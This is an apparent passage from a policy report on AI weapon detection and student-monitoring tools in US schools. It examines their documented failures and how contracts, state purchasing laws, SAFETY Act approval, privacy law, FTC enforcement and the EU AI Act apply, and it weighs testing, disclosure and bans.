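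Public-records requests have filled some of the gaps. In October 2023, two months after Baltimore County's board approved its Omnilert contract, a requester asked the district for every agreement with the company and received records (MuckRock, *Public Information Request*, 2023). A contract shows the price and what the company promised, but not how well the system performs.

A request in Lawrence, Kansas, revealed an implausible performance claim. The district forwarded Budington's questions to Gaggle, which cited a survey of school staff who used safety platforms. They reported that the platforms had helped prevent a median of one suicide for every 200 students over two years. At that rate, a district of 10,000 students would have prevented 50 suicides, but at the national rate for young people, about two deaths would be expected there in that time. The staff were probably counting students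 in distress.

Records requests can produce only records that exist, and Lawrence had no audits to release. The requests can also be slow. Student editors in Lawrence needed a federal judge's ruling to get an answer about the next vendor.

Incident databases depend on the press. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1213* (2025), the entry on Gaggle in Lawrence, is based on one newspaper article and dates from almost two years after the monitoring began. It links to another case from September 2025, in which police in Volusia County, Florida, arrested a 15-year-old after a Gaggle alert about a threat that the student said was not serious. A district considering Gaggle in 2024 would have found neither entry. Such databases can show buyers what kinds of failure to expect but not how common they are, because schools have no duty to report them and journalists mostly cover striking cases.

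### Contract terms

A district can require disclosure by contract before anything goes wrong, without a new law. The most useful term would require a monthly report listing every alert, what the object or message turned out to be, and what staff did about it.

By about March 2024, 19 months before Kenwood, such a report could have shown that very few of Baltimore County's alerts involved guns. Even if the district received only 2,000 alerts in two years, it would have had 300 resolved alerts by then, enough to establish this.

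A report of false alarms has to go to someone who must act on it. Lawrence's officials were already marking alerts as nonissues when the board renewed Gaggle in July 2024, but the board didn't ask for the count before voting. A contract or board policy could require the vendor to present the figures in public before every renewal. It should also define a false alarm, because Charles County's safety director could report no false positives while describing alerts about toy guns.

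An exit right lets a district leave without paying the remaining fees if the tool misses a stated target. It is most useful early on, while the school still has its old equipment and has not spent the money. Evolv's customers got an exit right late, through the Federal Trade Commission's order. According to Blad, the company offered 65 districts the chance to end their contracts and five accepted. Some of the other 60 were probably satisfied. Others may have stayed because they would get no refund and would have to find a replacement mid-year.

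Audit access would let an outside tester examine the installed system and publish the totals. Without it, a confidentiality clause can keep a bad result private, as happened with the report on knives that Evolv's detectors missed. The vendor should also have to announce software updates, because a test applies only to the version tested.

A contract for camera software should list the rooms the software covers. That list would have shown the gap in Antioch's cafeteria on the day Nashville signed.

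Vendors can reasonably object that they don't control a school's lighting, its staff or how carefully it records alerts. A fair contract would therefore tie the exit right to a trial both sides agree on. Bargaining power is a harder problem. A district with three schools can't make a national company accept unusual terms, but a state that writes a standard contract for all its schools might.

### State purchasing laws

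Several states have instead used their bargaining power in ways that helped one vendor. Salina Post (2024) reported that an early version of a 2024 Kansas bill named ZeroEyes as the product that would make districts eligible for part of a $5 million safety grant. The final version dropped the name, but a rival said four of the bill's eight conditions excluded every company except ZeroEyes. Legislators had seen ZeroEyes at an "informational" hearing, a format in which competitors could not make their case.

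Governor Laura Kelly vetoed the measure, writing that "we should not hamstring districts by limiting this funding opportunity" to one company's services. She wanted schools to be free to spend the money on communications systems or security staff, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

Michigan and Utah passed laws in 2023 requiring gun detection software to have federal approval as an anti-terrorism technology. Missouri and Iowa legislators used similar wording in 2024. Iowa's legislature delayed the requirement until July 2025, which gave ZeroEyes' competitors time to qualify.

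In Utah, the state board of education then chose ZeroEyes for every public school, including charter schools, according to the company announcement in Campus Security Today's *Utah State Legislature Funds Gun Detection Technology and Incident Management System* (2024). With a single statewide purchase, Utah could have paid for one thorough test and put the same reporting terms in every school's contract. But a mistake in choosing the product would also affect every school.

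Grants for one type of product also shift money from others. Fortune reported that Florida spent about $929,000 to put ZeroEyes in schools in two counties. Jason Stoddard, whose district in Charles County uses Omnilert, called AI weapons detection "absolutely wonderful" but probably not the priority for 95% of American schools. He said the grants crowd out things such as door locks, shatter-resistant windows and staff.

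### Bills and laws of 2025 and 2026

| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Weapon detection at the main entrances of every public school from July 2027 | Passed the House; reportedly failed in the Senate in April 2026 |
| South Carolina, Rhode Island | Similar requirements | No full vote in either chamber by late March 2026 |
| Tennessee | Grants for districts to pilot weapon detection | Proposed in 2025 |
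| Ohio | Grants for panic alerts or AI gun detection, and a state report by December 2027 | Proposed |
| Maryland | State study of weapon detection in middle and high schools | Became law in 2025 |
| Maryland | Statewide guidelines on AI in schools, with local policies to follow | In force since June 1, 2026 |
| Georgia | Panic alerts, faster transfer of student records, anonymous reporting | Became law in 2025 |

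Georgia came closest to requiring weapon detectors in schools. Xtract One's *While Georgia's HB 1023 Did Not Pass the Senate* reports that the bill failed, and the company had no reason to invent the failure because it sells weapon detectors. The summary of the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1023* mentions exceptions, funding and a definition of the equipment, but no accuracy standard.

The bill's funding was also too small for the AI detectors its supporters mostly discussed. It relied on about $69,000 a year in existing grants per school, which would buy an ordinary metal detector at Maryland's average price of $17,500 but not one AI unit at $100,000. Neither price includes the staff needed to run the equipment.

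The Georgia bill also covered elementary schools, where nearly every alert would be false because very few young children carry guns. Even supporters of the systems acknowledge that many false alarms can make the people searching bags less attentive and cause them to miss a real weapon, according to Insurance Journal's *Georgia Could Become First State With Weapons Detection in All Public Schools* (2026).

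Ohio's bill would at least produce some evidence, because the education department would have to report on the program. But according to the Ohio Legislature's analysis, the criteria for a product include successful deployment elsewhere. Without a definition of success, a vendor could cite Baltimore County, where officials still say the system works.

Maryland took a more cautious approach. Its 2025 law required the state's school safety center to study detection and request any available assessment of the technologies. A newer law requires the education department to write guidelines on AI and gives school systems 120 days after their release to adopt policies, AfroTech reported. The department can decide whether the guidelines cover gun detectors or only classroom chatbots.

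Lawmakers have done less about monitoring students' accounts. Georgia dropped a plan for a database that would have combined records to evaluate students' behavior, according to the Washington Examiner's *Brian Kemp signs school safety bill into law*. The database would have let officials connect warning signs held by different schools, but a false alert at one school could also have followed a student to the next.

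### What SAFETY Act approval certifies

The federal approval that Michigan and Utah required comes from the SAFETY Act, which Congress passed in 2002 to encourage companies to sell anti-terrorism products. Its basic level of protection, designation, caps a seller's liability at the amount of insurance the government requires it to carry. The Department of Homeland Security limits this protection to claims that arise from an act of terrorism. It would not help Omnilert in the Kenwood lawsuit, because a student whom police handcuffed over a bag of chips has no such claim.

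U.S. Code's *6 USC 441* lists "prior United States Government use or demonstrated substantial utility and effectiveness" among the criteria for approval, but the company applying supplies the evidence. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *FAQs*, the office in charge accepts no product samples and has adopted no technical standards for judging applications. Approval is not an endorsement. The public list, Department of Homeland Security's *Approved Technologies*, also includes palisade fencing, a baseball stadium's security program and a company's live active-shooter drills. It describes each product but gives no error rates.

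Omnilert announced its full designation in March 2025, two months after its system failed to flag the gun at Antioch and seven months before the false alarm at Kenwood. The company said such recognition goes only to "effective" products. Schools will be misled if they read the approval as a safety rating, because the department does not certify how many false alarms they will get or where they will put their cameras. For the same reason, neither failure shows that the department made a mistake.

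There is also a lower level for promising technologies that are still being tested. ZeroEyes received this developmental designation in March 2022, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations*, and had announced the full designation by November 2024. It therefore seems to have held only the developmental designation when Utah chose it for every school.

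ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo accurately said in Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers* that the designation limits customers' liability after an act related to terrorism. That is a legitimate reason for a school to prefer an approved product, but the designation would not have prevented any of the failures in these cases.

### Student-privacy law

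The main federal student-privacy law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), generally bars schools from releasing student records without a parent's consent. But it lets schools share identifiable information with contractors who work for them, so Gaggle can lawfully read students' files. Because FERPA controls who sees the records and not whether alerts are right, it would have allowed nearly everything that happened in Lawrence.

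FERPA fits the Vancouver leak much better, because the district gave reporters student documents without consent. But the law is enforced mainly through complaints made after a release. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that families can't sue under it, and the main penalty is the loss of federal funding, which would hurt the students whose privacy the school had violated. A contract that required a login for every document would have been more useful.

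Illinois requires schools to publish a list of the education technology companies they have agreements with, so parents can learn that a tool exists without filing a request. Minnesota restricts schools and vendors from monitoring what students do on school-issued devices, with exceptions that include teaching, an imminent threat to life, and compliance with federal funding rules. A school that uses the threat exception generally has to tell the family within 72 hours what it looked at and why.

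That notice could have helped Lawrence's photography students, who had to work out which pictures had disappeared. But the Minnesota law has two weaknesses. It covers devices, while Gaggle monitors a student's account even on a home computer. The exception for federal funding could also leave the rule with little effect if schools keep reading the Children's Internet Protection Act as requiring them to scan messages.

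### Consumer-protection enforcement

The FTC and state attorneys general can act against a company that makes deceptive claims, but they usually act late. The earliest Evolv contracts covered by the FTC's order date from April 2022, more than two and a half years before the settlement. The order still helps later buyers because it limits what Evolv can advertise without evidence.

The same law could apply to ZeroEyes' promise of zero false positives, which the clarinet lockdown contradicts. The law could not have prevented the lockdown, and it does little when a vendor tells the truth and a school mishandles an alert.

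### How the European Union would treat these tools

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, puts heavier duties on a list of "high-risk" uses and leaves most others alone. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties for the listed high-risk uses start on December 2, 2027.

| Use in a school | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Inferring students' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
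| Deciding admissions, grading, or watching for cheating during tests | High-risk |
| Face recognition of people passing a camera, as in Lockport | High-risk; live use for policing in public places is banned with narrow exceptions |
| Camera gun detection (Omnilert, ZeroEyes) | Not listed, with one possible exception |
| Walk-through screening (Evolv Express) | Not listed |
| Scanning students' writing for threats or self-harm (Gaggle) | Not listed |

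Most of the American tools therefore fall outside the strict rules. The ban on emotion recognition does not cover Gaggle because typed messages are not biometric data. The high-risk category for monitoring students covers only cheating in tests, so software that looks for cheating would face heavier duties than software that looks for suicidal thoughts.

The possible exception for cameras comes from another item on the list, AI used to dispatch emergency services or set their priorities. A gun detector that contacts the police automatically might qualify, while one that alerts a school office probably would not. If regulators read the item that way, the vendor would have to meet the high-risk duties or leave it to a person to contact the police.

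Under the Act, the maker of a high-risk system has to document its training data, look for bias, and state the system's accuracy in its instructions, including for particular groups where appropriate. A public school would have to assess the system's effect on people's rights before using it. In Lockport, SN Technologies would have needed results for its own algorithm instead of a miscopied summary of a federal test. The Act does not guarantee an outside check, however, because a maker that fully follows recognized EU standards can assess some systems itself.

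Other European law covers part of what the AI Act leaves out. Under the EU's general privacy law, Sweden's data protection authority fined a school board in 2019 for using face recognition to take attendance, although the families of the 22 students had agreed. The authority reasoned that families can't freely refuse a school. A European school that copied Lawrence would face the same objection, and its software would also collect data on health and sexual orientation, which the law protects especially strictly.

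### Which rule would have caught which failure

| Failure | Rule most likely to have caught it | When it would have acted | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood: police respond to a cancelled alert | Monthly alert reports to the school board | Up to 19 months earlier | Moderate |
| Florida: reviewer approves a clarinet | Publishing the share of approved alerts that were false | Before purchase | Low |
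| Antioch: gun never seen | List of covered rooms in the contract | At signing | High for the gap, low for the outcome |
| Utica: scanner misses a knife | Release of the full test results | Before the stabbing | High |
| Lawrence: most alerts nonissues | False-alert count before renewal | Eight months after launch | Moderate |
| Tennessee: arrest over a joke | Clearer threat-reporting law | Before the message | Moderate |
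| Vancouver: exposed files | Security terms in the contract | Before the release | High |
| Lockport: untested face recognition | Accuracy evidence as a condition of state money | Before installation | High |

Tennessee is the only case where the law made the failure more likely, because it required immediate reports to the police. If the law had required a trained person to speak to the student first, unless danger seemed imminent, Fairview's staff would have had a lawful reason to wait.

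The Kenwood row is rated only moderate because the report would have shown a pattern without fixing it. Someone would still have had to conclude that a principal should not receive alerts that were nearly always wrong. The Florida row is rated lower because ZeroEyes could have published a good record and the reviewer might still have approved the alert about the boy in camouflage.

### Testing, disclosure or a ban

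People who accept these facts still disagree about what governments should require. One camp wants independent testing before schools can buy these systems. After Kenwood, Baltimore City councilman Mark Conway called for hearings on how officials buy them and argued that "we need a more rigorous process of vetting", ArcaMax reported. The city had its own $5.5 million Evolv contract. The argument for a mandate is that a single school can't detect a rare failure or afford a laboratory, while one good test can serve thousands of schools.

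Companies and legislators treated a narrow approval under the SAFETY Act as proof of quality, and they could do the same with a new testing certificate. Published detection and false-alarm rates for each setting would be harder to misuse than a pass mark. The certificate should also expire when the software changes substantially.

A second camp would make vendors disclose their results but leave the choice to districts. This fits Kelly's and Stoddard's reasoning, because a large city high school and a rural elementary school face different risks. A local board can also consider things that laboratory tests don't measure, such as whether students feel safer, as students at Apalachee did.

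The cases suggest that disclosure alone changes few decisions. Lawrence's officials had their own records of false alerts, yet the district kept scanning, and most of the districts that could leave Evolv stayed. Those choices may have been sound. But superintendents also have a reason to keep detectors, because they would be blamed for a shooting that followed a removal and face little blame for many pointless searches. EdSurge's *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (2025) compares digital surveillance with active shooter drills, another safety measure that schools feel pushed to adopt. Disclosure works better when it comes with a vote that officials have to explain.

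Vendors object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, as Gaggle argued in Lawrence, or help attackers, as Evolv has argued. Neither objection applies to the number of alerts and how staff resolved them. A state could share detailed test results with school safety officials and publish only the overall rates.

Layers of security help when each can stop the others' mistakes. School leaders object that critics judge one tool as if it were the whole system, and Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) describes a "layered approach" that includes safety assistants, school officers, cameras, secure entrances and a second detection system. At Kenwood, the safety office stopped a false alarm, but the principal and the school officer, who were also layers, then revived it.

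Supporters of mandates, including Georgia's Chuck Efstration, ask why schools should have less protection than courthouses. Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant, replied that schools are not airports and don't run a secure checkpoint from opening to closing. Two shootings at a Dallas school support his point. In April 2024 a student walked through the school's metal detectors and later shot a classmate, which school police blamed on human error. A year later another student shot four people after a classmate let him in through a side door. A law that funded equipment but not staff would not have prevented either shooting.

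The third camp would ban some tools, as New York did with face recognition. A broad ban on weapon detectors would stop false alarms over laptops, but it would also remove detectors that find guns. In March 2026, Nashville police arrested a 17-year-old after an AI detector found a loaded handgun in his backpack.

A ban makes more sense when even a perfectly accurate tool would do harm. Software that passes a student reporter's notes to the principal does harm when it works as designed, and testing it or publishing its error rate would not prevent that. The San Diego researchers suggest a narrower limit on account monitoring, under which scanning would continue during the school day but happen at other times only if families opted in. But many families would never sign up, including some whose children were in danger, so schools would lose some of the late-night alerts that Gaggle's defenders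 value most.
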